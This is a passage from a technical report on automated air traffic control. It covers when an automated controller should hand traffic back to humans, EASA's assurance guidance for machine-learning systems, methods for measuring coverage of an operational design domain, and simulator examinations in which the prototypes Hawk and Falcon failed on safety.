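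Diedrich's 287 seconds would fit into most of these intervals, but that figure covers only one conflict. If a controller had to take over 12 aircraft and give each an instruction, deciding and speaking would add about 13 seconds for every aircraft after the first. Even if the controller understood the whole situation immediately, the last aircraft would take about seven minutes to finish its manoeuvre with the same margin. Waiting for the first request to deviate could therefore leave too little time to hand back a busy sector. The forecast should trigger the handover, with the request as a backup.

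### Late, missing and wrong data

Mallard needs current positions for every aircraft and a reliable way to send clearances. A late position is dangerous mainly because aircraft are fast. At 8 NM a minute, a position that is 12 seconds old is 1.6 NM behind the aircraft, and after 38 seconds the error equals the 5 NM horizontal separation minimum. If two aircraft are flying towards each other at that speed, the calculated distance between them is wrong by 5 NM after 19 seconds.

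Software can detect late data from its time stamp if the time stamp is right. If a fault repeats old positions with new time stamps, the software has to detect that the reported positions have stopped changing. Participants in Diedrich's expert workshop and survey wanted controllers to see how old the data behind any proposed solution was. Three also doubted whether they could trust the rest of an automated system after one part had failed. Diedrich's revised procedure gives at most 30 seconds' warning after a partial failure before all flights return to the controller. That may be enough to get the controller's attention, but resolving a conflict takes much longer.

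Data link can be slow, unreliable or unavailable. Messages can take up to 90 seconds, according to the workshop participants, and an aircraft covers 12 NM in that time. Some aircraft have no data link, and others have incompatible equipment or unintended disconnections. Eurocontrol keeps a list of reliable users. An automated system can leave unsuitable aircraft with the controller from the start because their equipment is known before they arrive, but a disconnection in flight comes without warning.

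Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre has allowed for this in ARGOS, an automated system it is developing. Diedrich quotes its rule for flying without supervision: if an aircraft loses data link or has not carried out a clearance within two minutes, the traffic must stay safe for a certain period while the controller gets back into the loop. This resembles ensured separation, because the plan already includes time for the handback and does not depend on detecting the fault early.

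Attackers can cause communication failures too. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 post by the US government's audit office, describes several past attacks on aviation communications that delayed flights and put airport safety at risk. GAO found that the US aviation regulator had more work to do to prevent such attacks. The failure of an entire control system is at least obvious to the people who have to deal with it. One such failure disrupted UK flights in September 2026, the second within a month (Euronews' *UK flights disrupted after second air traffic control glitch in month* (2026)).

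Errors that don't disrupt the simulation are harder to catch. If the twin uses the wrong wind, every simulation may still run normally and show aircraft safely apart. A 30-knot wind error along the route puts an aircraft 5 NM from its predicted position after ten minutes. Mallard's geometric triggers would offset some of this error, but a conflict between crossing flights could appear much later in the forecast than it should, or not at all.

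Software can look for such errors by saving its predictions and comparing them with later radar positions. If only one aircraft is away from its predicted position, the crew may not have followed a clearance, or the flight plan may be wrong. If most aircraft flying in one direction are ahead of their predictions and most flying in the other are behind, the wind is a better explanation. The check takes several minutes and needs data from outside the model. A twin that makes predictions from spoofed positions and checks them against more spoofed positions could miss the error.

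### Aircraft that do something else

Even a crew that complies takes time to respond. In the studies collected by Diedrich, a turn or a change of level appeared on the controller's display an average of 17 seconds after the end of the clearance, and a change of speed appeared after 25 seconds. Turns took an average of 69 seconds to complete, and changes of level took 176. An alarm after 17 seconds would therefore go off for about half of all normal responses, while a long wait would use up the time needed to correct a real failure.

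A level bust, in which an aircraft climbs or descends through the level at which it should have stopped, is a more urgent failure. At 2,000 feet a minute, the aircraft covers the vertical separation minimum in 30 seconds. If an alarm sounds once it is 300 feet past its level, about 20 seconds remain, which is less than a data-link message may take. Many aircraft also transmit the level that the crew have selected on the autopilot. Where available, this is a much better signal, because comparing it with the clearance can reveal a mistake before the aircraft reaches the wrong level.

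Ensured separation does not fully protect against level busts, because an aircraft cleared to climb to 1,000 feet below another is safe only if it levels off there. A lateral gap would help, but adding one for every climb would use up much of the sector's capacity.

Crews are right to disregard conflicting air traffic control instructions when the collision avoidance system tells them to climb or descend. An automated system then has to stop sending that aircraft instructions and check whether its new path affects other aircraft. Diedrich would return the flight to the controller at this point at the latest, and also when the short-term conflict alert is active or the crew select an emergency transponder code. These codes (7700 for a general emergency, 7600 for radio failure and 7500 for unlawful interference) identify the problem clearly, but crews select them only after it has begun.

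Some aircraft can now take over from their own crews. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for the international controllers' federation, describes three systems:

- On the Airbus A350, if the cabin loses pressure and the crew do not react within 15 seconds of the alert, the autopilot starts a rapid descent. If the aircraft was following its programmed route, it moves about 3 NM to the right of it and transmits code 7700.
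- Several Dassault business jets turn 90 degrees left and descend to 15,000 feet when cabin pressure falls too far above 30,000 feet with the autopilot on.
- Garmin Autoland, fitted to various smaller aircraft, chooses an airport and lands there. It usually flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning, and announces its intentions by radio.

The Airbus manoeuvre takes an aircraft away from traffic on its original route, but in Mallard's airspace it could lead the aircraft towards other traffic. Suppose an A350 is flying north along the centreline and moves 3 NM to its right, which is east. Southbound aircraft that Mallard has moved to their own left are also east of the centreline, at 3.5 NM. The descending A350 would be 0.5 NM from the middle of their lane.

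According to IFATCA, ICAO has no standard message for announcing that an aircraft is flying itself in an emergency. An automated system that reads only data link also couldn't use Garmin's spoken announcement, and would have to rely on the transponder code and the change in flight path. Emergency autoland systems can also activate by mistake. After an object struck a small jet near Austin, Texas, in September 2024, Autoland activated twice for ten seconds before the pilot landed normally. An automated controller that treated every activation as final could rearrange a sector for an emergency that had already ended.

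### When only one aircraft changes lane

In the earlier head-on conflict, Mallard instructs each aircraft to move 3.5 NM to its own left. If one misses the message and stays on the centreline, they pass 3.5 NM apart instead of 7, which is 1.5 NM less than the separation minimum. If each also strays 1 NM towards the other, they pass only 1.5 NM apart.

They approach each other at about 16 NM a minute and lose separation roughly 13 seconds before they pass. To prevent this, someone has to notice that the second aircraft has not turned and change the level of either aircraft in time. The following table gives a simple estimate for a controller doing this by radio.

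| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automation waits for the turn to appear | 30 s | Average plus two standard deviations, from figures in Diedrich |
| Controller notices the alarm and decides | 5 s | Diedrich |
| Controller instructs the crew | 11 s | Diedrich |
| Aircraft visibly starts to climb | 17 s | Diedrich |
| Aircraft climbs 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute | 40 s | Illustration |
| Interval between loss of separation and passing | 13 s | Geometry |
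| **Total** | **116 s** | |

The aircraft must therefore be at least 31 NM apart when they receive the original clearances. If those clearances are sent by data link, the automation may have to allow another 90 seconds for delivery before it can detect a problem, which would raise the required distance to 55 NM. The estimate includes no extra time for a controller who is busy or has to work out what the automation was doing.

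The controller should give the new level to the aircraft that has already responded. The other crew may have a radio problem, may be dealing with an emergency, or may still turn when the delayed message arrives. Repeating the instruction to them could waste most of the remaining time.

Mallard would usually have much more time than this, because its 15-minute radio check should make it separate the two aircraft while they are still far apart. It would have less time if the conflict appeared suddenly or one aircraft had just entered the sector. Kent and colleagues describe no simulated disturbance in which one aircraft complies and the other does not. That case would be easy to add. If Mallard failed the test, it could put the aircraft at different levels before moving either sideways.

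### One event, several failures

A single spoofing event can affect most of the list. EASA's listed symptoms include false positions, aircraft clock shifts and false terrain warnings. A false position undermines the lane and any surveillance based on the aircraft's broadcasts. A clock error can disrupt data link, because messages are timestamped and the receiving system may reject one that appears too old. A false terrain warning may prompt the crew to climb without a clearance. The automation could then detect a navigation problem, a communication problem and a noncompliant aircraft, all from the same cause.

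Storms combine failures differently. Several crews ask to deviate at about the same time, so the radio becomes busy and replies slow down. Aircraft that miss an instruction or follow it late are then harder to distinguish from those that have left their routes with permission.

Whether the assumptions fail independently affects any estimate of how often an automated system will leave its ODD. For example, if two assumptions each fail 1% of the time, both fail at once for about 9 seconds a day when the failures are independent, but for more than 14 minutes when they always have the same cause. Simultaneous failures also limit the choice of fallback. During spoofing, a lane change sent by data link relies on two things that may already have failed, while a change of level given by radio relies on neither.

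The triggers below could form the start of a working boundary for Mallard or a similar system. Thresholds marked "illustration" are examples that designers would have to test.

| Assumption | Observable trigger | Warning time | Safest first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route structure: one aircraft | Radar shows it more than 1 NM from its lane (distance from RNAV 1; use as an alarm is an illustration) | Seconds to minutes, depending on how fast it is straying | Separate it from its neighbours by level |
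| Route structure: interference | Three aircraft drop to NIC 0 within a minute, or radar and broadcast positions differ by 1 NM (illustration) | None before it starts; perhaps 30 minutes of usable inertial navigation under jamming (illustration) | Stop lane changes and separate traffic by level |
| Weather: forecast | Storm expected within 10 NM of a route (illustration) | Up to about an hour (illustration) | Limit new traffic and start handing back the route |
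| Weather: request | First crew asks to deviate | 5–10 minutes (illustration) | Hand back that flight and those near it, keeping them at different levels |
| System health: surveillance | Positions more than 12 seconds old (illustration) | Another 7 seconds before a head-on distance is wrong by 5 NM | Stop new clearances and alert the controller |
| System health: data link | Connection lost, or no manoeuvre within two minutes (ARGOS rule in Diedrich) | Only the margin already built into the plan | Controller contacts the aircraft by radio |
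| System health: digital twin | Several aircraft more than 2 NM from predictions made five minutes earlier (illustration) | Minutes at most, and none if the same fault affects the check | Stop new plans, secure separate levels and hand back the sector |
| Compliance: late turn | No visible turn 30 seconds after the crew receive the clearance (illustration based on Diedrich) | About 70 seconds to complete a rescue in the example above | Change the level of the aircraft that responded |
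| Compliance: level bust | Selected level differs from the clearance, or aircraft is 300 feet past its level (illustration) | About 20 seconds after the second trigger | Controller instructs both aircraft by radio |
| Compliance: emergency | Collision avoidance manoeuvre, or code 7700, 7600 or 7500 (Diedrich) | None | Send that aircraft no automated clearances, keep others away and hand it back |

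## Whether a system can be shown to work throughout its declared limits

Triggers like those in the table can show that a system has left its ODD. A regulator would also want evidence that the system works everywhere inside the ODD, including under rare combinations of conditions. EASA has published detailed guidance on gathering this evidence for machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from training data. Researchers at DLR have turned parts of that guidance into working methods but have tested them mainly on collision avoidance between two aircraft.

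### What EASA asks of a learned system

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to start with a concept of operations. This describes who will use the system, which tasks the human and the machine each perform, and what happens in typical situations. It must also cover cases where the system does not perform as expected.

The developer then sets limits on operating conditions at two levels, with an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the learned component alone. The car industry uses "ODD" for the whole system, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. In EASA's vocabulary, Mallard's four conditions would therefore form an operational domain.

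The component's limits are often narrower than the system's, because the model may perform well enough in only part of the system's range. Occasionally they are wider, because extra training data can improve the model. The limit on one parameter may also depend on another. For example, a system might accept stronger winds when the sector has fewer aircraft.

EASA calls the evidence about the trained component learning assurance. Experts review whether the ODD has the right parameters and ranges. The developer shows that the data are complete, covering every part of the ODD, and representative, with each condition in the right proportion. During operation, the system must monitor whether it is still inside the ODD and detect inputs unlike its training data. EASA expects developers to assess completeness case by case, combining several methods and relying heavily on expert judgement, rather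 than applying a single prescribed test.

The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale. At Level 1, the AI only informs or advises. At Level 2, it can also decide and act, while a human monitors it and can intervene in every action. At Level 3, the human steps in only after an alert, or not at all. An automated controller that handed back control before reaching its limits, so that nobody had to watch it, would be at Level 3 and outside this guidance. EASA also gives each system one permanent level, based on the most it can do, so a developer could not get a lower level by having the system hand back difficult traffic.

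### Rules still in preparation

EASA's concept paper is not binding. In November 2025, the agency published its first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, which would set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal is meant to apply those standards to particular fields of aviation. As of September 2026, EASA had not responded to the comments on the first proposal or published the second, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

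EASA (2026) released a third version of the concept paper for comment in June. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. The guidance most relevant to an unsupervised automated controller is therefore less settled than the rest.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that regulators can already ask developers: what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and whether the human's role is realistic when something goes wrong. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are preparing a joint certification process, ED-324/ARP6983, which Werner and colleagues expected to appear in 2026.

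The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's AI strategy from the same year are more general, and neither sets out a coverage test like EASA's. The FAA separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it favours introducing AI in small steps. The CAA's strategy builds on the UK government's principles for AI, such as safety, transparency and accountability.

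### From a concept of operations to a list of parameters

Werner and colleagues offer a procedure for turning a general description into specific limits. They applied it to collision-avoidance software, but the same steps would work for a learned component that predicts aircraft climb rates in a system that separates traffic.

The concept of operations comes first. It describes how controllers work now, why the work should change, what the new system does, and how controllers and the system divide the tasks. It includes scenarios, such as the system stopping an aircraft's climb below a conflicting flight, or handing control back to the controller when a storm closes the route.

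Developers then search the scenarios for relevant conditions and sort them into three groups. Scenery is fixed, like routes and sector boundaries. The environment includes weather and connections to outside equipment. Dynamic elements are the aircraft and the system itself. Each condition gets a row in a table that marks it as included or excluded and gives its values. More rows may come from industry standards and experts, and each new row may require a new scenario.

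The developer next breaks the system's job into small functions, such as "detect conflict" and "predict climb", and identifies those that use machine learning. For each learned function, the developer goes through the operational domain again and keeps the conditions that affect that function. This second table, the ODD, also records how often each value should occur and which sensor supplies it. An extra group covers conditions that come from other parts of the system, such as the age of the radar data. The developer can then choose the model's inputs.

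For the climb predictor, some of the rows might look like this (all values are invented):

| Condition | Whole system | Climb predictor | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,000–24,500 feet | 5,000–26,500 feet, to improve predictions near the limits | Transponder |
| Wind | Up to 120 knots | Up to 120 knots, in the proportions found in past forecasts | Weather forecast |
| Storm within 10 NM of a route | Excluded | Excluded | Weather radar |
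| Aircraft type | All jets with data link | 30 types with enough recorded flights | Flight plan |
| Aircraft weight | Any permitted weight | Not an input, but the data must include light and heavy aircraft | Often unknown on the ground |
| Age of position data | Up to 12 seconds | Up to 12 seconds | Surveillance system |

The row for aircraft type shows why the two levels are useful. A rare jet could be inside the system's domain but outside the predictor's. The system would then need another way to handle it, such as a standard climb model with wider margins, or it could leave that flight with the controller.

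DLR has also tried this for air traffic control itself. In *Towards an Operational Design Domain for Safe Human-AI Teaming*, Stefani, Jameel and colleagues (2024) defined an initial ODD for a digital team partner that helps controllers detect and resolve conflicts. They generated conflict scenarios from the ODD and ran simulations both inside and outside it. The paper deals with what EASA calls collaboration, in which human and machine share goals, reassign tasks as they work and each hold some of the authority. For such a team, the ODD should probably also specify how flights are divided between human and machine, because a conflict between two flights that the machine controls is a different problem from one in which the human controller may turn the other aircraft at any moment.

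### Ten billion cells

One way to check completeness, which EASA gives as an example, is to divide every parameter into bands. Each combination of bands forms a cell, and the developer counts how many data points fall into it. With $n$ parameters and $k$ bands each, the number of cells is:

$$N = k^n$$

Dividing each of ten parameters into ten bands gives ten billion cells. Testing each cell once would take about 116 days at one test per millisecond, and two more parameters would raise this to about 32 years. A test for air traffic control would probably take longer than a millisecond. Mallard's digital twin needs 72 seconds to simulate an hour of traffic. At that speed, one machine would take about 23,000 years to run ten billion one-hour tests.

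Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, reduce the number of cells before testing by combining related parameters where possible and removing combinations that are impossible or harmless. Their method then lists the cells that remain empty so that developers can create scenarios to fill them, and coverage is sufficient only when no cell is empty.

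They tried this on VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

| Variable | Bands at first | Bands after simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference, up to 1,500 feet either way | 100 | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach, up to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
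| Previous advice | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then used physics to remove more. If the other aircraft flies level and one's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, only some altitude differences can still lead to a near collision, which the paper defines as passing within 100 feet vertically. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest such difference in feet is:

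$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \frac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)$$

With ten seconds left, this is 633 feet, so the researchers removed cells with larger differences, along with all cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells, about 60% fewer than before. A set of 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that a very large data set can miss most of an ODD.

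The saving is less secure than the paper suggests. Most of it came from fixing the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice, so the result does not cover encounters in which both aircraft climb or descend. Restoring the other aircraft's 32 bands would raise the number of cells from 192,000 to more than six million.

The rule about aircraft moving apart also removes some dangerous cases, although Stefani and colleagues say that no safety-relevant combination is lost. Suppose one aircraft is 50 feet below the other and descending at 300 feet a minute, five seconds before they pass. It will pass 75 feet below the other, which is a near collision by the paper's definition. A better rule would remove a cell only if the aircraft would also be far enough apart when they pass.

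A full cell is weak evidence in any case, because a single data point is enough to fill it. The researchers stress that a full cell shows only that someone has tested the region, not that the system behaved correctly there.

### Full cells in the wrong proportions

Data can cover every part of an ODD and still misrepresent normal operation. If 99% of a climb predictor's test flights were by light aircraft, its average error would reveal little about its accuracy for heavy ones. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the data with a target distribution for each parameter.

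Their first candidate was the chi-squared test, a standard statistical check that EASA also mentions. It was unsuitable because the data set was too large. Suppose half the data should fall into each of two bands, but the actual shares are 50.2% and 49.8%. A sample of 1,000 points would pass the test, but 1.97 million points would fail it by a wide margin, even though the difference hardly matters.

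The researchers replaced it with two measures of how large the difference is. Cramér's V divides the chi-squared result $\chi^2$ by the number of data points $n$ and takes the square root. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the target share $P$ of each band with its actual share $Q$:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}, \qquad D = \sum P \log\frac{P}{Q}$$

Both are zero when the data match the target exactly. In the two-band example, V is 0.004 regardless of the number of points, and the researchers consider any V below 0.1 excellent.

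The two measures can still disagree. In the vertical collision-avoidance data, altitude differences covered about 90% of the bands but clustered within 500 feet of zero. The researchers' scale rates the divergence of 1.04 as a clear failure but the Cramér's V of 0.17 as good. The divergence is very sensitive to empty bands. The target, a broad bell curve, was also only an expert assumption, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters probably cluster near small differences.

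Air traffic control has an advantage here because recorded radar data could supply realistic targets. But a test set that is both complete and representative may have to be enormous. If the rarest cell should hold one in ten million samples, filling it without distorting the proportions takes about ten million samples. A more practical approach would use one set with realistic proportions to estimate normal performance and another with many rare and dangerous cases to look for failures.

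### From two aircraft to a sector

DLR's coverage method is meant for larger problems than VerticalCAS, but its developers have not yet demonstrated it on one. A busy sector would be an extreme case. With 12 aircraft, each described by six parameters (two for position and one each for altitude, speed, heading and rate of climb), it would have 72 parameters. Dividing each parameter into ten bands would give $10^{72}$ cells. If fixed routes reduced each aircraft to three parameters (lane, level and distance along the route), there would still be $10^{36}$ cells.

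The constraint based on physics also loses its force when a system plans further ahead. Two aircraft approaching each other at 16 NM a minute can lose 5 NM separation within $t$ minutes only if they start no more than this far apart:

$$d_{\max}(t) = 5 + 16t \text{ NM}$$

The distance is 37 NM for a safety net that looks two minutes ahead, so developers can ignore many pairs of aircraft, but it is 965 NM for Mallard's hour-long forecast, which rules out almost none.

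Testing every pair of parameter values is less demanding than testing every full combination. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA anticipates this pairwise coverage in its guidance. Ten parameters in ten bands have 4,500 pairs, and each test covers 45 of them, so pairwise coverage needs at least 100 tests instead of ten billion. However, it can miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as a strong wind, a slow pilot and a third aircraft in the way.

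Testing aircraft in pairs has the same limitation. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and developers could test the possible encounters between two aircraft quite thoroughly, but these tests would miss the new conflicts that resolving one encounter can create with other traffic.

The methods therefore carry over best to parts of an automated controller, such as its climb predictor or its conflict detection for two aircraft. For a whole sector, developers could use a few summary parameters: the number of aircraft, the number of simultaneous conflicts, the share of flights climbing or descending, and the distance to the nearest storm. Dividing each of these four parameters into ten bands gives only 10,000 cells. Checking which cells have been tested would reveal large gaps, such as a lack of tests with busy traffic near storms. It would not justify claiming complete coverage, because two sectors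 in the same cell may differ greatly in difficulty.

### Limits derived from data

Instead of writing down limits first, developers can derive them from conditions that the system has already met. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat every recorded condition as the centre of a small region that fades towards its edge. A new condition gets a score between 0 and 1 from each centre, depending on how close it is. The method combines the scores $\alpha_i$ into one:

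$$\alpha = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \alpha_i)$$

If two centres give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the combined score reaches a threshold.

An ODD defined from data can capture relationships that a table of separate ranges would miss. Aircraft may fly slowly at low altitude and fast at high altitude, but rarely slowly at high altitude. Separate ranges for speed and altitude would allow that last combination, while an ODD based on the data would exclude it. To test how well such gaps are excluded, researchers removed a region from data for the vertical collision-avoidance system. The simplest shape that enclosed the remaining data wrongly included 55% of test points from the missing region. The new method included 4.2%, and only 0.55% after the researchers marked the region's recorded points as outside the ODD.

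They also compared the derived limits with the known ones for two systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal collision avoidance. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known limits. But it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known ODD. Limits derived from sparse data can therefore be much too narrow. These figures can't be used to predict how often the method would reject ordinary traffic, because half the test points came from all over the parameter ranges.

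A region with plenty of data may also be unsafe. A dangerous situation that controllers often handled would appear in the records and so fall inside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues therefore see the method as supporting expert judgement, not replacing it.

### Two ways for a monitor to fail

A runtime monitor compares current conditions with the ODD while the system operates. It can miss an exit from the ODD, which leaves the automation in control outside its limits, or it can trigger a handback while conditions are still within those limits. For a given monitor, a stricter threshold usually reduces missed exits but increases needless handbacks.

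Christensen and colleagues set their monitor's threshold by choosing how often it may wrongly reject a valid condition, and they allowed 10% in their collision-avoidance tests. That rate would be far too high for a sector. A monitor that checked every five seconds would make 720 checks an hour and wrongly reject about 72. Many of these errors would cluster, since traffic changes little in five seconds, but the controller would still get frequent false alarms. Limiting false rejections to one in 100 hours would require an error rate of about one in 72,000 checks.

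The monitor could wait for six bad checks in a row before raising an alarm. This would filter out brief errors but delay a real warning by 25 seconds, during which a cruising aircraft flies more than 3 NM. Some triggers, such as an emergency code, should therefore raise the alarm immediately, while gradual ones, such as growing prediction errors, can wait for confirmation.

Christensen and colleagues suggest adding warning zones before the actual boundary, because the score falls gradually as conditions move away from the data. In air traffic control, an early warning might stop the system from accepting new flights, and only a stronger one would start a handback. A false early warning would then reduce capacity somewhat but would not hand the controller a full sector unnecessarily. The zones would need careful scaling, because in the vertical test the boundary was at 0.992 on a scale that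 ends at 1.

The guarantee on false rejections also holds only if future conditions resemble the data used to set the threshold, and the researchers have not tested what happens when conditions change. New routes or aircraft types could cause a burst of needless handbacks, at least until developers updated the ODD.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to an ODD is that a list cannot include conditions nobody thought of. Suppose a developer in 2022 had listed the loss of satellite signals but not spoofing. An aircraft whose reported position was false could then satisfy every condition on the list while flying outside its lane. Covering every cell would not help, because none of the parameters would distinguish a true position from a false one.

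Werner and colleagues follow an automotive standard that treats any condition missing from the table as having no effect on the system. They require developers to validate that assumption, and EASA wants experts to review the list for completeness. Both steps can find conditions that one team overlooked and another knows about, but they are less useful for finding conditions that are new to everyone.

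Deriving the ODD from data helps with unfamiliar combinations, since the monitor rejects them even if nobody predicted them. But the monitor can only reject combinations of quantities it measures. Spoofed positions may look ordinary, so they would score high.

Monitoring results as well as causes is a better answer. Comparing predictions with radar positions can expose a wrong wind forecast, and it could also have caught spoofing before anyone had added it to the ODD, because the comparison does not depend on knowing the cause. However, it works only after the aircraft has begun to deviate, so the plan still needs a safety margin.

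Experience can then extend the list of conditions. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, propose a loop in which the ODD generates simulated scenarios, a monitor checks them, and developers use the results to refine the ODD. Simulations can reveal that a known condition matters more than expected, but a simulator contains only what someone has put into it, so new kinds of conditions are more likely to be found in incident reports and unexplained prediction errors in real traffic.

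Given this objection, no one can claim that an ODD is complete in an absolute sense, because coverage can be measured only against the chosen parameters. An ODD is still useful as a record of what developers have considered and tested, provided that the system's safety does not depend on its list of parameters being complete.

### An agent that learns nothing

EASA's 2024 guidance classifies only systems that contain at least one machine-learning model. Mallard's rules are hand-written, but its digital twin contains trained models. If Mallard used the same twin in operation, the combined system would probably come under the guidance because of the twin's models. The guidance would not apply if neither the agent nor its simulator contained a trained model, although the draft guidance on symbolic AI may eventually cover such a system.

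Ordinary aviation rules would apply either way. EASA notes that an air traffic service provider must carry out a safety assessment when it changes its functional system. EU Regulation 2017/373, which the UK retained after leaving the EU, defines that system as a combination of procedures, people and equipment. The provider would therefore have to assess the controller's new role and the handback as well as the software. Since 2023, the EU has also had rules for certifying air traffic management equipment or declaring that it conforms, and for approving the organisations that design and produce it.

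Some of the testing is easier for a rule-based system than for a neural network, because the rules give developers a list of cases to work through. Mallard has 36 classes of conflict and six ranked groups of tactics, so there are at most 216 combinations, and developers could test each one many times with different winds and pilot delays.

But a rules-based system faces traffic just as varied as a learned one does, and the 216 combinations involve only two aircraft at a time. Testing whether Mallard can plan for a whole sector in full traffic requires realistic exercises and someone qualified to judge the result.

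## Simulator examinations of automated controllers

Carvell and colleagues adapted a course for trainee controllers to test automated systems. The adapted course, Machine Basic Training, provides realistic exercises and qualified judges. Two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon, took its examination in 2025, and NATS instructors failed both on safety.

### A trainee course for machines

New NATS trainees spend five months on the Area Basic course. Besides classroom lessons, they work through about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector, where someone plays the pilots and answers the trainees' radio calls. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and "human factors", which includes resilience after a mistake.

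UK regulation prescribes what the course must cover. Carvell and colleagues started from the 39 objectives that the college assesses through practical exercises, leaving out subjects such as aviation law that have written or oral exams. In 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors, they turned these objectives into more specific behaviours and decided which to examine. They dropped behaviours that would make an agent harder to build but were not central to keeping aircraft apart.

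The final list has 64 entries. Of these, 39 are in scope (a different list from the original 39), 3 are partly in scope and 22 are out of scope.

| Scope | What a trainee does | What an automated system does |
|---|---|---|
| In | Solves head-on, crossing and catching-up conflicts | The same |
| In | Detects and corrects own errors | The same |
| Partly in | Allows for wind | The same, but examiners can switch the wind off for agents that cannot handle it |
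| Partly in | Agrees entry and exit conditions with other sectors | Meets agreements that the exercise fixes in advance |
| Out | Speaks to crews and checks that they repeat clearances correctly | Sends text commands in a fixed format |
| Out | Decides which crew to call first | Can instruct several crews at once |
| Out | Handles aircraft without a transponder | Sees every aircraft as if it had one |

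These omissions are reasonable in a test of conflict solving, but they remove several ways for a system to leave its ODD. Controllers catch misunderstandings by listening to crews repeat clearances, so without that step the examination largely assumes that aircraft comply. Agents also have an advantage because they can instruct six crews immediately, while a trainee needs more than a minute at Diedrich's average of 11 seconds per spoken instruction.

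### Three hidden exercises

Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like. The examination uses three other 30-minute exercises, which the college also keeps hidden from trainees. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and grades every competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The examination has no fixed pass mark, and the assessor may excuse a small, isolated error but not a pattern of them.

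To test whether instructors grade consistently, the researchers mixed recordings of trainees with recordings of agents. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs. Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two instructors rank the same runs, averaged 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both were clearly higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Instructors graded agents as consistently as they graded trainees.

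The two figures are really one piece of evidence. If $m$ instructors rank the same runs, the average rho follows from W:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58, which is moderate agreement. That is probably enough to tell a good run from a poor one but less reliable for a borderline pass. The judges are also connected to the agents' developers. NATS runs the college and is a partner, with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, in Project Bluebird, which built the agents and the digital twin.

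The examination takes place in the twin, so the researchers also had to show that aircraft there fly as they do in the college's simulator. They replayed trainees' clearances in the twin and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals.

| Exercise | Trainee runs | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 NM | 10 feet | 100% |
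| 2 | 16 | 0.26 NM | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 NM | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The limits on position error were 2.5 NM horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation minimums. The researchers checked by hand that aircraft with larger errors did not create or remove a conflict. Two aircraft could each be within the 2.5 NM limit and the distance between them could still be wrong by as much as 5 NM, but the average errors were about a tenth of the limit.

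The exercises therefore reproduce the college's simulator well, but not necessarily real traffic. Exercises designed for the twin's more varied, probabilistic aircraft were still future work. Pepper and colleagues call simulations without random variation an incomplete basis for judging an agent that must cope with uncertainty.

### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, discussing practice exercises with instructors and studying training materials. Its main rules keep aircraft apart. A second set shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. If two aircraft need to exchange levels, for example, Hawk can turn both so that they are far enough apart sideways while one climbs and the other descends. Procter and colleagues report that it plans no further than its next clearance.

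Falcon searches for a complete plan that represents each flight as a series of points with a level at each. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly generates variations on the plan, scores them and moves the search towards the better ones. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first finds its most efficient path. It then identifies the aircraft this path would affect, and the aircraft that those affect in turn, and optimises the whole group together.

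| Agent and date | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | Safety, controlling, planning, coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required the search to meet each aircraft's exit conditions. Its highly optimised paths were less like the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches.

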